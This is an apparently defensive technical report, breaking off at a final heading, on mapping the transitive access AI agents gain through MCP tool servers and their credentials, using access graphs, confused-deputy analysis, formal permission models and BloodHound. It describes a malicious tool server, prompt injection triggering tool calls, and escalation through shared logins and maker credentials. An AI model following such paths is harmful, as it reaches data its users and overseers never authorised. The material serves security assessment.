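# Inferring which resources an AI agent can reach through trusted tool servers

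## Agents, tool servers and the credentials between them

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and calls tools to carry out a task. With the right tools, it can search a mailbox, edit a file, query a database or start a machine in a cloud account. Most of these tools belong to separate programs called tool servers, and the server usually holds the password or key for the system behind it. An agent can therefore reach a payroll database even though nobody granted the agent access to it. To find such access, a security team has to work out which servers the agent can call, which tools they offer, which credentials they hold and what those credentials give access to.

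Suppose a developer wants Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to find the email addresses of ten customers who used a new feature. The addresses sit in a PostgreSQL database, where Claude Code has no account. Anthropic documents a common way round this. The developer installs DBHub, a small program that connects agents to relational databases, and gives it a connection string: one line of text with the database's address and a database user's name and password. The request then runs like this:

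1. Claude Code starts DBHub and fetches the list of tools it offers, one of which runs queries.
2. The model writes a query and calls that tool.
3. DBHub logs in to the database with the name and password from the connection string and runs the query.
4. The rows go back through DBHub to Claude Code, which adds them to the text the model is working from.

The database processes this as an ordinary query from an ordinary user. Anthropic advises using a read-only user so that the agent's queries can't modify data, but the agent can still read every table that user can read. The customer table is the resource in this example. A resource is anything worth protecting that a path can end at, such as a file, a database, a mailbox or a code repository.

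### The protocol between agent and server

Claude Code and DBHub can work together because both implement the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the MCP software kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times as many as earlier in the year.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* calls the protocol's three participants the host, client and server. The host is the application a person uses, such as Claude Code or the code editor VS Code. It creates a separate client to maintain its connection to each server. The server is the program at the other end of that connection, wherever it runs. For questions of access, the host and its clients together count as the agent.

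A client sends `tools/list` to learn what tools a server offers and `tools/call` to use one. The main fields for each tool are its name, description and input schema. These fields don't have to identify the account the tool works under, so a tool list alone may show that an agent can run database queries but not which database or account it uses. A server can also change its list while the connection is open. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one registry for the model, so an agent with a database server and an email server can use both sets of tools in the same task.

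In MCP, a "resource" is data that a server offers for reading, such as a database schema. From here on, this report uses the word in the much broader sense given above.

### What a configuration entry contains

A person normally connects a server by adding an entry to a configuration file. For DBHub it would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "mcpServers": {
    "db": {
      "command": "npx",
      "args": ["-y", "@bytebase/dbhub",
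               "--dsn", "postgres://reader:PASSWORD@db.internal/shop"]
    }
  }
}
```

The label `db` is arbitrary. The host runs the command with the arguments after it, and here the last argument is the connection string, which includes the password. Many entries also have an `env` field, which sets environment variables for the server and often holds API keys. An entry for a server on another machine has a `url` instead of a command. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* lists two more optional fields for these entries, `headers` for a token and `oauth` for sign-in through a browser.

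Careful users keep the secret out of the file. VS Code can prompt for a key when the server first starts and store it separately, and several hosts accept a reference such as `${API_KEY}`, which they replace with the variable's value. An example in OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol*, a documentation page for the coding agent Codex, sets `bearer_token_env_var` to `FIGMA_OAUTH_TOKEN`. Anyone who tries to work out access from such a file gets only the credential's name, which may suggest the service it belongs to, as `FIGMA_OAUTH_TOKEN` does, or be as generic as `API_KEY`.

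Claude Code treats certain well-known credential variables, including `ANTHROPIC_API_KEY` and `NPM_TOKEN`, as empty when a remote server's URL or headers refer to them. This prevents a project's configuration file from being used to send the user's own credentials to an arbitrary server. The file can therefore appear to give a server a credential that the server never receives.

Claude Code keeps private server entries in a file in the user's home directory and reads shared ones from `.mcp.json` in the project's root, which a team can commit to its repository. If the same server name appears in both files, Claude Code uses one entry in full and ignores the other, so an inventory that counts every entry will include servers the agent never starts.

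A server's entry in a configuration file doesn't mean that the user has consented to its use. Claude Code prompts for approval before using a server from a shared project file in an interactive session, but loads the same server without a prompt in unattended runs. VS Code separates three decisions: trusting a server to start, authenticating to the external service, and approving individual tool calls. A tool server is "trusted" once the user has allowed it to start. That user has agreed to run a program, but may not have considered how much the password stored in it gives access to.

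### Local and remote servers

DBHub in the example is a local server. The host starts it as a subprocess on the user's machine and exchanges messages with it over the standard input and output streams, a transport that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls stdio. A local server usually runs with the user's own operating-system privileges. In the MCP setup guide, the entry for a file server lists two directories the server may use, Desktop and Downloads, but the guide warns that the process has the permissions of the user's account. The server's code enforces the two-directory limit, and the operating system would let the process open the user's SSH keys as well.

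Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) write in *AgentBound* that many MCP servers run as subprocesses of the agent and inherit its privileges without any isolation. They reproduce part of a malicious "Google Maps" server whose tool description looks harmless, but whose code assembles a different network address from character codes and uses it in place of Google's. A local server's reach can therefore reasonably be defined as either what its operator set it up to reach or what the process could reach if its code were faulty or hostile. Under the second definition, the server can often reach everything the user can. A tool that maps access has to choose between these definitions, and the choice affects its output more than most of the finer settings do.

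A remote server runs on someone else's machine, and the agent connects to it over HTTP. The error-tracking company Sentry, for example, runs its MCP server on its own platform, where one server handles many clients. The user's configuration holds a URL and perhaps a token. The provider keeps any credential the server uses to access the systems behind it, so someone who examines the user's laptop won't find that credential there.

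Each server thus has two connections, one from the agent and one to the resource, and the checks on them can differ completely. In the DBHub example, only the connection to the resource uses a credential, the database password, because the host writes to its own subprocess. Remote servers can also accept connections from agents without authorization, because the Model Context Protocol makes it optional.

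### Kinds of credential

A static API key is a string that a service issues once and accepts until someone revokes it. Anyone who has the key can use it. The password in a connection string works much the same way.

A bearer token is any token that a service accepts from whoever presents it, without further proof of identity. The client sends it in the `Authorization` header of each request. The term does not imply any particular lifetime. For example, a GitHub personal access token, which a user generates by hand and pastes into a configuration, is a bearer token that works much like a static key.

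OAuth is the standard behind the browser page on which a user signs in and agrees to let one application use another. An authorization server then issues the application an access token limited to certain permissions, called scopes, and often to a short lifetime. In MCP these are bearer tokens too, so a thief can use a stolen one until it expires. Their main advantage over a static key is that the limits on scope and lifetime reduce the harm a thief can do.

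A cloud role is a named set of permissions in a cloud account, such as the right to read one storage bucket. A program that takes on the role receives temporary credentials for it. Searching files for secrets may not reveal these credentials, because a program on a cloud machine can typically fetch them from a metadata service at a fixed internal address. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns of attacks in which a malicious server supplies that address to a client to extract the cloud credentials.

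### Why a server may not pass a token on

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes how a client gets access to a remote server that uses authorization. The client first sends a request without a token, and the server refuses it and directs the client to an authorization server, where the user signs in through a browser. The client then requests an access token and must use the `resource` parameter to identify the MCP server the token is for. It sends the token with every later request, and the MCP server must check that it is the token's intended recipient, usually called the audience.

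Many tool servers need to call another service, such as a calendar API. Forwarding the client's token would be easy, but Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids it. The tool server must use a separate token issued by the calendar's authorization server, and it must reject any incoming token that was not intended for it.

Practical problems arise when a calendar, a payroll system and a tool server all accept the same token. Anyone who takes over the tool server can collect tokens from its callers and use them on payroll. Even without an attacker, the calendar's log may attribute a forwarded request to an identity other than the tool server that sent it, which makes an incident harder to reconstruct. Rate limits and request checks that depend on the token's audience stop working. The calendar may also treat a token as already validated when the tool server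 only relayed it. Security engineers call this last failure a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has none.

When a server obeys the rule, anyone tracing access through it can examine two steps separately, each with its own credential. The rule does not specify whose rights the second credential carries. It may be a token for the person who made the request, so that the calendar checks that person's rights. This is called on-behalf-of access. Or it may belong to a single service account that the server uses for all its callers, in which case an agent can reach records that its own user could not open.

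Most agent systems today use a shared account, according to MongoDB's *The Three Questions Agent Security Has to Answer* (2026). The user signs in to the agent, the agent calls its tools under a service account, and the database records "the agent" as the actor. MongoDB draws on conversations with customers and gives no count, so "most" is an impression, but more than one of those customers admitted to using shared tokens without being able to guarantee that one user's request stays out of another's data. MongoDB recommends issuing a new token at every step, bound to the next service and still tied to the original user. This fails if a downstream service accepts any validly signed token without checking that it is the token's intended audience. A specification can require this check, but some servers may not implement it, and it would take surveys to find out how many deployed servers check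 tokens at all.

### Access graphs

An access graph puts all of this into one structure. Its nodes are agents, servers, tools, credentials, identities and resources. A directed edge from one node to another means that the first can use or control the second, and each edge on a path is a hop. Access that an agent has through one or more intermediaries, and not by a grant of its own, is transitive access. The DBHub example has five hops:

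| Hop | What the edge means | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code → DBHub | can call | configuration entry |
| DBHub → query tool | offers | the server's tool list |
| query tool → connection string | uses | configuration entry, plus some knowledge of how DBHub works |
| connection string → database user | logs in as | the string itself |
| database user → customer table | may read | permissions inside the database |

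No record shows that Claude Code can read the customer table. This has to be inferred by combining the five facts, which come from different places. A scanner limited to the developer's laptop can trace the access as far as the database user, but can't determine that user's rights.

Security testers drew graphs like this of Active Directory, the Microsoft system in which companies keep their user accounts, groups and computers, before there were AI agents. *Six Degrees of Domain Admin*, a 2016 DEF CON talk, describes the standard attack, which was slow. A tester gathered credentials, looked for machines on which they gave administrator rights, moved to those machines and started again, seeing the whole route only at the end. The talk introduced the term "derivative admin" for administrator rights that a person has by chaining other rights together. Suppose Alice belongs to the helpdesk group,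 the helpdesk administers a certain workstation, and the administrator of the entire network is logged in on that workstation. Alice can take the administrator's credentials from the workstation's memory and use them to control the network, even though nobody gave her that right.

The talk's tool, BloodHound, collects such facts and searches them for paths. In *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack*, Robbins, one of the tool's three creators, quotes a 2015 remark by John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Robbins says that BloodHound, released a year after that remark, finds in seconds what used to take days or weeks by hand. The first version had only three node and edge types, according to SpecterOps' *10-Year BloodHound Anniversary Pt. 1*, and its creators came to see it as a map of relationships that already existed. With version 8.0, they opened it to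 data from other systems, including GitHub and the data platform Snowflake, according to Help Net Security's *BloodHound 8.0 debuts with major upgrades in attack path management*.

Agent graphs use the same method, but a path means something different. Alice has to steal something to follow hers, whereas every hop from Claude Code to the customer table is part of the software's normal operation, and a single tool call travels the whole path. The user doesn't have to initiate that call, because an attacker can trigger it by planting text in a web page or a support ticket, which is called prompt injection.

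### What an access graph measures

*Agent security in the enterprise*, a guide OpenAI published in August 2026, distinguishes three quantities that are conflated when the end points of such paths are treated as the damage an agent could do. An agent's reachable surface is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after security controls take effect. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential outcome it can bring about before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

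OpenAI's example is an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. It reads sensitive records and prepares messages to outsiders, so its reachable surface is broad. Requiring a person to approve each message limits what the agent can send. But approval comes after the agent has read the records, and it does not block any other permitted route by which the data could leave.

An access graph estimates the reachable surface, mainly its data and systems. It covers actions only as far as its edges distinguish reading from writing, and outside destinations only if someone has included them as nodes. The effective blast radius also depends on controls that seldom appear as edges, such as a filter on outgoing traffic or a cap on payments. Estimating the maximum completed effect requires knowing which actions need approval. If the developer in the DBHub example had to approve every query,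 the graph would be the same, but the agent could no longer read any rows on its own.

None of the three quantities determines what an agent is allowed to do. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that detects that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but its task never included signing a new contract. A graph would correctly show a valid path to the payment system, but that path would not authorise the renewal.

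The measures can move in opposite directions. VS Code's optional sandbox for local servers on macOS and Linux can reduce the resources an agent can reach by blocking a server from reading chosen files and restricting the network domains it may contact. But when the sandbox is on, VS Code approves the server's tool calls automatically, so the agent can do more with the resources still within reach without a person's approval.

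## How separate relationships combine into access to a resource

The inference in the DBHub example follows a general rule. If an agent may use a server, the server offers a tool, the tool uses a credential and the credential opens a resource, then the agent can reach the resource. A program can apply the rule in this form, in which each capitalised word stands for anything that fits:

```
can_reach(Agent, Resource) if
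    may_use(Agent, Server)       and
    offers(Server, Tool)         and
    uses(Tool, Credential)       and
    opens(Credential, Resource)
```

An agent can reach a resource if at least one combination of server, tool and credential meets all four conditions. The DBHub example had a fifth hop because it listed the connection string and the database user separately, whereas "credential" covers both here.

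Under the rule, an agent can call every tool on any server it may use. This is usually right for MCP. According to *AI Identity* (2026), an agent that authenticates to an MCP server gets access to all of the server's tools without a separate check for each one. If a host blocks particular tools, the graph needs edges from the agent to the individual tools it may still call.

Joining the last two conditions is riskier because it assumes that a tool can do anything its credential permits. For example, a tool may run one fixed query on an invoice table but log in with an account that can also read salaries. The rule then derives access to the salaries, which the agent can't get unless the tool's code has a flaw. A fifth condition could cover the operations a tool can perform, but a tool's name and description may not give enough detail to fill it in. Without that condition, the rule tends to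 overreport access. The rule also treats every fact as true or false, whereas some scanners assign each edge a confidence score.

Some paths continue past the first resource. Suppose the credential opens a shared folder, and a script in that folder contains a key to the company's cloud account. The agent can read the key, and can use it if it also has a tool that accepts keys, such as a shell. A credential chain is a path on which one credential gives access to the next. Chains can have any number of links, so joining four lists once won't find them all. A scanner has to keep following edges until it finds nothing new.

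### An invoice agent and a personnel database

Pillar Security's *Insufficient Understanding of Agent Reachable Graph*, an entry in a catalogue of AI risks, gives a one-sentence example. An agent built to process invoices has access to the HR database through a shared MCP server, and nobody mapped this access when they built the agent. The details below are invented to expand that example.

The agent uses two servers. The invoice server has one tool, `find_invoice`, which looks up an invoice by its number. The reporting server, which the whole company shares, has a tool called `run_query` that accepts any database query. Whoever set up the invoice server reused a login that already worked, so both servers connect as the database user `reports`. That makes eight edges:

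| No. | Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | invoice agent → invoice server | may use |
| 2 | invoice agent → reporting server | may use |
| 3 | invoice server → `find_invoice` | offers |
| 4 | reporting server → `run_query` | offers |
| 5 | `find_invoice` → `reports` login | uses |
| 6 | `run_query` → `reports` login | uses |
| 7 | `reports` login → invoice database | opens |
| 8 | `reports` login → personnel database | opens |

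Each of these edges could have passed a review on its own. The reporting server needs the personnel database for HR's reports, and the invoice agent needs the reporting server for monthly totals.

### Searching the graph

Breadth-first search is the standard way to find everything the agent can reach. It explores the graph in order of distance, using a queue of nodes still to process and a mark on every node it has already found:

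1. The search marks the invoice agent and puts it in the queue at distance 0.
2. It takes the agent out, follows edges 1 and 2, and queues the two servers at distance 1.
3. It takes out each server in turn and queues the two tools at distance 2.
4. `find_invoice` leads to the `reports` login, which joins the queue at distance 3. `run_query` leads to the same login, which already has a mark, so the search doesn't queue it again.
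5. The login leads to both databases, at distance 4. Neither has outgoing edges, so the queue empties and the search ends.

If the search also records which node first led it to each new node, it can trace back from the personnel database and print a shortest path as evidence.

A depth limit stops the search from following edges out of any node at the maximum distance. With a limit of three hops, this search would find the login but neither database. Breadth-first search reaches each node by a shortest route first, so a limit of *d* hops returns exactly the nodes within *d* hops. Depth-first search, which follows one route as far as it can before trying another, can miss some of those nodes if it marks nodes in the same way. It can reach a node by a long detour, stop at the limit just beyond it, and later ignore a shorter route because the node is already marked. The marks already prevent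 both searches from looping. The limit mainly keeps reports readable, but a low one can hide a credential chain.

The search processes each node and edge at most once, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes plus edges. Repeating it for every agent multiplies that time by the number of agents, but the total is still short.

Listing every path takes much more computation. Suppose a company has 20 agents that may all use the same 10 servers. Each server offers 10 tools, each tool can use any of five shared logins, and each login opens the same 50 tables. The graph has 1,050 edges but 500,000 paths from an agent to a table, because the choices at each stage multiply while the edges only add up. There are only 1,000 pairs of agent and table to report, and one shortest path for each pair is normally enough to show that the access exists.

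### Whose rights apply

When Clara, a clerk in accounts payable, asks the invoice agent about a payment, the database checks what `reports` may read without checking Clara's own permissions. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes this as how MCP systems generally work: the systems behind a tool server authorize requests on the server's identity alone and can't see which agent sent them. Through the agent, Clara can therefore read anything the `reports` login can, even if HR has barred her from the personnel database.

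An access graph can use an acts-as edge to record that an agent or server works under another identity's rights. That identity may be a service account, such as `reports`, or a person. With Microsoft's maker credentials, for example, an agent uses the rights of the person who built it.

With on-behalf-of access, the database would check Clara's rights instead. The server's own permissions still matter, because it can obtain tokens only for services it has approval to call. The agent can therefore reach only resources that the user may open and the server may request. MongoDB recommends also checking the agent's own permissions, and allowing an action only when the permissions of the requester, the agent and the tool all allow it.

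The derivation rule's last condition, that the credential opens the resource, must therefore be replaced with two conditions, that the server is allowed to request a token for the resource and that the user is allowed to open it. The conclusion must also specify the user, because the same agent can now reach different resources depending on who runs it. A scanner can repeat the search for every user, which multiplies the computation by the number of users.

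An older problem in network security has the same structure and a similar running time. *Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) gives algorithms for checking whether someone can move data improperly across a network of individually accredited computers without defeating any computer secure enough to be trusted with that flow. For C computers, L links, D classes of data and U classes of user, its most general algorithm takes time O(CD²U² + LDU). Tracking users and data makes the search slower, but the running time stays polynomial.

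Signing in through a browser doesn't guarantee on-behalf-of access. Huang and colleagues describe servers that obtain authorization once and reuse it for every later caller. If an HR manager signs in first and Clara's agent makes the next call, that call runs with the manager's rights. The configuration file can look the same whether a server reuses one person's authorization or acts on behalf of each caller.

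Another gap appears when one agent gives a task to a second agent, which then calls the tool server. OAuth authenticates only the last connection, as *AIP* (2026) points out, and its token doesn't record the earlier delegation. The server can check that the token is valid, but it can't tell from the token whether the first agent was entitled to hand over the task.

### Recomputing the example

Suppose the company retires the `reports` login and switches both servers to on-behalf-of access. The invoice server may request tokens only for the invoice database, while the reporting server may request them for either database. Clara may read only invoices, and Omar, who works in HR, may read only personnel records.

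When Clara runs the invoice agent, it can reach the invoice database through either server but cannot reach the personnel database. When Omar runs it, the invoice server gives it no access, because that server can request only the invoice database, which Omar may not read. The agent can still reach the personnel database through the reporting server. That may be acceptable, since Omar can read those records anyway, but it means the agent's access to the personnel database depends on who runs it.

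Now the security team removes edge 2, so that the invoice agent may no longer use the reporting server:

| Arrangement | Reach with all edges | Reach without edge 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared `reports` login | invoices and personnel, by four paths | invoices and personnel, by two paths |
| On behalf of Clara | invoices, by two paths | invoices, by one path |
| On behalf of Omar | personnel, by one path | nothing |

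Under the shared login, removing the obvious edge doesn't remove the personnel database from the result, because the invoice server also logs in as `reports` and the path through `find_invoice` remains. This is the weak join described earlier. If `find_invoice` runs only one fixed query, the agent has lost its practical route to the personnel records. If an attacker can insert extra database commands into the invoice number, the route is still open. The graph is the same in both cases, so somebody has to read the tool's code to tell which applies.

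Removing edge 8, from the login to the personnel database, would cut both paths but also break HR's reports. A better fix would be to give the invoice server its own login with access only to invoices, and to remove edge 2. In larger graphs, standard minimum-cut algorithms can find the smallest set of edges whose removal separates an agent from a resource, without listing the paths. They account for which edges the business needs only if someone assigns weights to the edges.

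### The confused deputy

If Clara gets salaries through the `reports` login, the reporting server has acted as a confused deputy. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler was in a directory called SYSX, and users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. Tymshare gave the compiler permission to write files in SYSX so that it could collect statistics on how people used the programming language. SYSX also held the billing records, in a file called BILL. When one user gave BILL as the name of the output file, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

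Hardy argues that the code for writing the output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong when the compiler received the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the user and its own licence, and no way to specify which one to use for which file. Checking for the name BILL wouldn't have been a general fix, since SYSX contained other sensitive files. Tymshare added a system call that let a program "switch hats" between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two.

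Hardy's preferred solution is a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the user for the output file. A user with no capability for BILL could not pass one to the compiler.

`run_query` has the same problem as the compiler, because the caller names a table and the server supplies the authority to read it. On-behalf-of access partly fixes this, since the caller now supplies some of the authority along with the request. It's closer to switching between the server's authority and the user's than to passing a capability, because the token still covers everything the user may open and the table's name arrives separately.

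*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) turns the idea into a formal definition. A confused deputy occurs when there are a user, a deputy and a privilege such that:

1. the user lacks the privilege;
2. the deputy has it;
3. the user sends the deputy a request;
4. as a consequence, the deputy exercises the privilege.

Clara's case meets all four conditions, whether she was prying or had only asked for "everything on J. Smith". But the definition is too broad. When the compiler writes its own statistics file, the user's request also causes it to use a privilege the user lacks, which is what Tymshare wanted. Many useful services work this way. For example, a tool that returns a department's average salary must read individual salaries that its users are not allowed to see. Someone with an access graph and a list of users' rights can therefore find possible cases of a confused deputy, but must know the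 tool's purpose to decide which are mistakes.

### Two formal models of agent permissions

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a permission graph to define when an agent's action is secure. An edge from one node to another means that the first has permission to access or influence the second. A confused deputy occurs when the agent accesses a target that it has an edge to but the user doesn't. In the paper's example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent fetches them from an HR database that only the agent may open.

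This test looks up individual edges and doesn't combine them. It assumes that an edge from the agent to the HR database is already recorded. In the invoice example, nobody recorded such an edge, and the difficulty is finding it. The derivation rule could supply the missing edge, but derived edges must stay separate from permission edges. If a program added every derived edge to the permission graph, it would also derive one from Clara through the agent to the HR database. Clara would then appear to have permission, and the test would miss the violation.

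Siu and colleagues use the same graph to check where data goes. Before an agent can mention one user's stored grocery budget to another user, the graph must contain an edge that permits the flow. Checking this at runtime requires knowing where each piece of information in a tool call came from. They define an ideal function that returns these sources, and acknowledge that real systems can only approximate it.

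*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) likewise recommends keeping two graphs, one for who passed authority to whom and another for where content came from. The first determines what authority is available for a tool call, and the second determines whether the content that prompted the call is entitled to use that authority. An access graph contributes only to the first, so it shows the same path to the personnel database whether Omar asks for salaries himself or a supplier hides the request in the text of an invoice.

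The second model prescribes what a system should enforce. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, require authority to narrow whenever one agent calls another. If the caller has tool set T₁ and the called agent has T₂, the call may use only T₁ ∩ T₂. Along a longer path, the available tools are the intersection of the sets at every node:

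T(path) = T₀ ∩ T₁ ∩ … ∩ Tₖ

A path can't have a tool that one of its nodes lacks. The strictest security profile on the path applies to the whole path, a human approval required at any node remains required, and paths above a maximum depth are refused. In one test sketch, a planning agent that may search and write calls a worker that may search, write and send email. The worker can't send email on the planner's behalf because the planner isn't allowed to send email.

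This is stricter than on-behalf-of access, which checks the user's rights at the service and needn't consider what tools the calling agent has. It can also defeat the purpose of specialist agents, because a planner can delegate email only if it has authority to send email itself. *DelegateGuard* (2026) starts from a grant for the user's task that specifies the purpose, data labels, operations, destinations and depth of delegation. Each delegation can only narrow this grant. The user's authorization then sets the outer limit, although an intermediate agent still can't pass on authority it didn't receive.

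Intersection describes a system's actual reach only if something enforces it. If the planner and worker above run without such a runtime, email can still go out through the worker, and a scanner that intersected their tool sets would miss it. Intersection also doesn't limit what a shared tool can access. If two agents both have `run_query`, it remains after the intersection and still logs in as `reports`. The policy algebra's separate checks on user roles and data classes could block the query if the data is labeled correctly.

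Tripathi and colleagues tested their runtime on 1,936 actions, of which 842 violated a policy, and compared it with a system that checked only user roles and lists of allowed tools. Their runtime blocked, restricted, redirected or held for approval 94.8% of the violations, against 67.1% for the simpler system. Task completion fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. The runtime caught all 104 attempts to escape a strict profile by going through a sub-agent, the case the algebra directly addresses. It missed 8 of 112 unauthorized tool calls, mainly because its information about the tools was incomplete. The proofs assume that this information is correct, and the paper leaves cyclic call graphs to future work. A scanner depends on much the same information, so errors in that information would affect it too.

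### When the question has an answer

The search above assumes that the graph doesn't change. But agents may be able to change permissions, for example by creating an API key or adding a colleague to a group. We then have to determine whether any sequence of changes could give the agent access, and how hard this is depends on which changes are possible.

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this question in a very general form. They represent a system as a table with a row for each subject (such as a running program), a column for each object (such as a file), and a set of rights in each cell. A fixed list of commands can change the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. In one of their examples, which closely resembles the derivation rule, a subject may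 read a file indirectly if it has an "indirect read" right over another subject that may read the file.

"Protection in Operating Systems" defines the "safety" question as whether some sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell of the access matrix that didn't have it. The paper proves that no algorithm can answer this for every system. The proof uses permissions to simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each cell of the machine's tape is a subject, and rights record the symbol in the cell and the machine's current state. When the machine runs out of tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right appears if and only if the machine reaches its final state, which no algorithm can predict in general.

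The result assumes that the system's designer can choose any commands of this form and that these can create unlimited subjects. The number of kinds of right is finite throughout. If no command can create anything, the question becomes decidable but is complete for polynomial space, which probably means that the worst cases take exponential time. Harrison and colleagues also found an algorithm for systems in which every command performs a single operation, but they considered this class too restricted to be realistic. Tripunitara and Li later found a faulty assumption in the proof of that case's complexity, as they describe in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*. A definite answer may still be possible for a particular system.

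In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system for which the question takes only linear time. This became the take-grant model. As Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets it out, the model is a graph that can change in four ways:

- **Take:** if x has the "take" right over y, x can acquire any right that y has over z.
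- **Grant:** if x has the "grant" right over y, x can give y any right that x has over z.
- **Create:** x can create a new node and give itself any rights over it.
- **Remove:** x can give up rights it has over another node.

If every node is an active subject, x can acquire a right over z exactly when some node already has that right and a chain of take or grant edges connects that node to x. If different nodes hold parts of a set of rights, x needs a connection to each. The edges may point either way, because two cooperating subjects can pass rights in both directions. Passive objects such as files complicate the conditions, but the test still takes time proportional to the number of nodes plus edges. This holds even though subjects can create unlimited new nodes, so unlimited creation alone doesn't make the question undecidable. The test is efficient because there are only these four rules,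 and it assumes that every subject cooperates. Snyder also gives a test for theft, in which no original owner of a right grants it away.

In most tool calls, the server passes data to the agent but not the right to access the source. DBHub, for example, sends Claude Code rows from the database but never the password. Bishop's *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* covers such cases with additional rules for information that moves without a transfer of rights. Under one of them, if x can read from y, y can read from z, and x and y are both active, then information can flow from z to x. An access graph relies on the same inference, with the agent as x, the tool server as y and the database as z. Bishop assumes that any flow that can happen has happened, which is also a sensible assumption for a security team estimating exposure.

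Bishop also reports that safety is undecidable for a system that can create new subjects and objects but never deletes anything, even when each command checks only two conditions. The derivation rule has four conditions but creates no new nodes, so it can add only finitely many edges. A program that applies it repeatedly must therefore stop, and with a fixed set of such rules it does so in polynomial time. A scanner that models agents creating new accounts and keys loses this guarantee unless it restricts the possible changes, as take-grant does, or limits how many nodes the agents can create.

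A separate undecidability result concerns what an agent will choose to do. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe an agent instructed to simulate a given program and delete the root directory if and only if the program finishes. A checker that could always determine in advance whether such an agent would exceed its permissions could also determine whether any given program finishes, which is impossible. The argument assumes that agents can carry out arbitrary computations and that the checker must be right about every agent. An access graph doesn't attempt this prediction, because it contains the path to deleting the root directory whenever the agent has a tool that can do so, even if the program never finishes.

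## BloodHound's map of Microsoft agents

To apply the derivation rule, a company that uses Microsoft's products has to collect facts from several of them. Employees build agents in Copilot Studio, which requires little programming, and those agents can start automated workflows in Power Automate. The accounts of people and programs are in Entra ID, the company's directory, and many of the resources are in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. In July 2026 SpecterOps, which makes BloodHound, announced an extension that joins facts from all four products in one access graph. The extension, which *Expanding attack path management to the AI frontier* (Kohler, 2026) described as a preview, is part of BloodHound Enterprise, the commercial version of the tool.

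### What the graph contains

Shamir (2026), in *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise*, lists what the extension models:

| Product | Nodes | What the edges record |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio | agents | who owns an agent, who may use it, whose identity it acts as, which connections and flows it uses |
| Power Automate | flows, connections | which flow calls another, which connections a flow uses |
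| Entra Agent ID | blueprints, blueprint principals, agent identities | who owns or administers them, which identities belong to a blueprint, which service principal each identity corresponds to |
| Azure AI Foundry | projects | roles that cover a whole Foundry account |

A connection is a saved sign-in to another service, such as SharePoint. A service principal is an Entra account for a program. Entra Agent ID gives agents their own accounts. Foundry is another Microsoft platform for building agents. BloodHound already had nodes for service principals and Azure resources, so a path that starts at an agent can continue through those nodes.

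This list has no separate entries for MCP servers or their tools. Copilot Studio adds MCP servers as connectors, according to Microsoft (2026), so a server may appear in the graph only as a connection. The graph would then show that an agent uses the connection, but not what each tool on the server can do.

Shamir counts `AZAgent_ActsAs`, which runs from an agent to the identity it works under, among the most important edges in the extension.

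### An employee, an agent and its maker

In Copilot Studio, the person who builds an agent is called its maker. When a maker adds a tool that requires sign-in, the agent can use either the maker's credentials or those of the person talking to it. If it uses the maker's, the service behind the tool checks the maker's permissions, regardless of who is talking to the agent.

Shamir follows a path from a low-privileged employee to a sensitive Azure resource. It has three hops, and there is a good reason for each:

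| Hop | Setting | Why someone might approve it |
|---|---|---|
| employee → agent | the employee may use the agent | the maker built it for employees |
| agent → maker | the agent signs in with the maker's credentials (`AZAgent_ActsAs`) | users don't have to sign in to every service |
| maker → Azure resource | the maker has access to the resource | the maker's job requires it |

The employee has no rights in Azure and doesn't need any. Someone reviewing access to the resource will find only the maker, whose access is legitimate, while someone reviewing the agent will find a list of employees who may use it. Together, the three settings extend the maker's access to everyone on that list, although whoever granted the maker access never agreed to this.

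Some agents need maker credentials to work. Microsoft's documentation describes a control that lets administrators forbid these credentials for a whole group of agents, with immediate effect on existing ones. Agents that run on a schedule then fail, because every tool call needs a user who can sign in. In the graph, the change would remove the middle hop for every agent in the group without changing employees' access to the agents or makers' access to Azure.

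Shamir's path continues to everything the maker can reach. As with the derivation rule, though, the agent's tools may not be able to use all of that access. This limit offers less protection when an attacker can edit the agent, because, as Shamir points out, a co-author may be able to change the agent's instructions and tools while it continues to use someone else's credentials.

It's unclear how often makers use their own credentials, and neither Microsoft nor the security company BeyondTrust gives a count. Microsoft writes in a post that Copilot Studio sets tools to the user's credentials by default, but also that maker credentials are the default for certain tools. BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio*, based on months of reverse-engineering these agents, reports that the product often selects the maker's credentials by default. The default may differ from tool to tool.

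### Public agents

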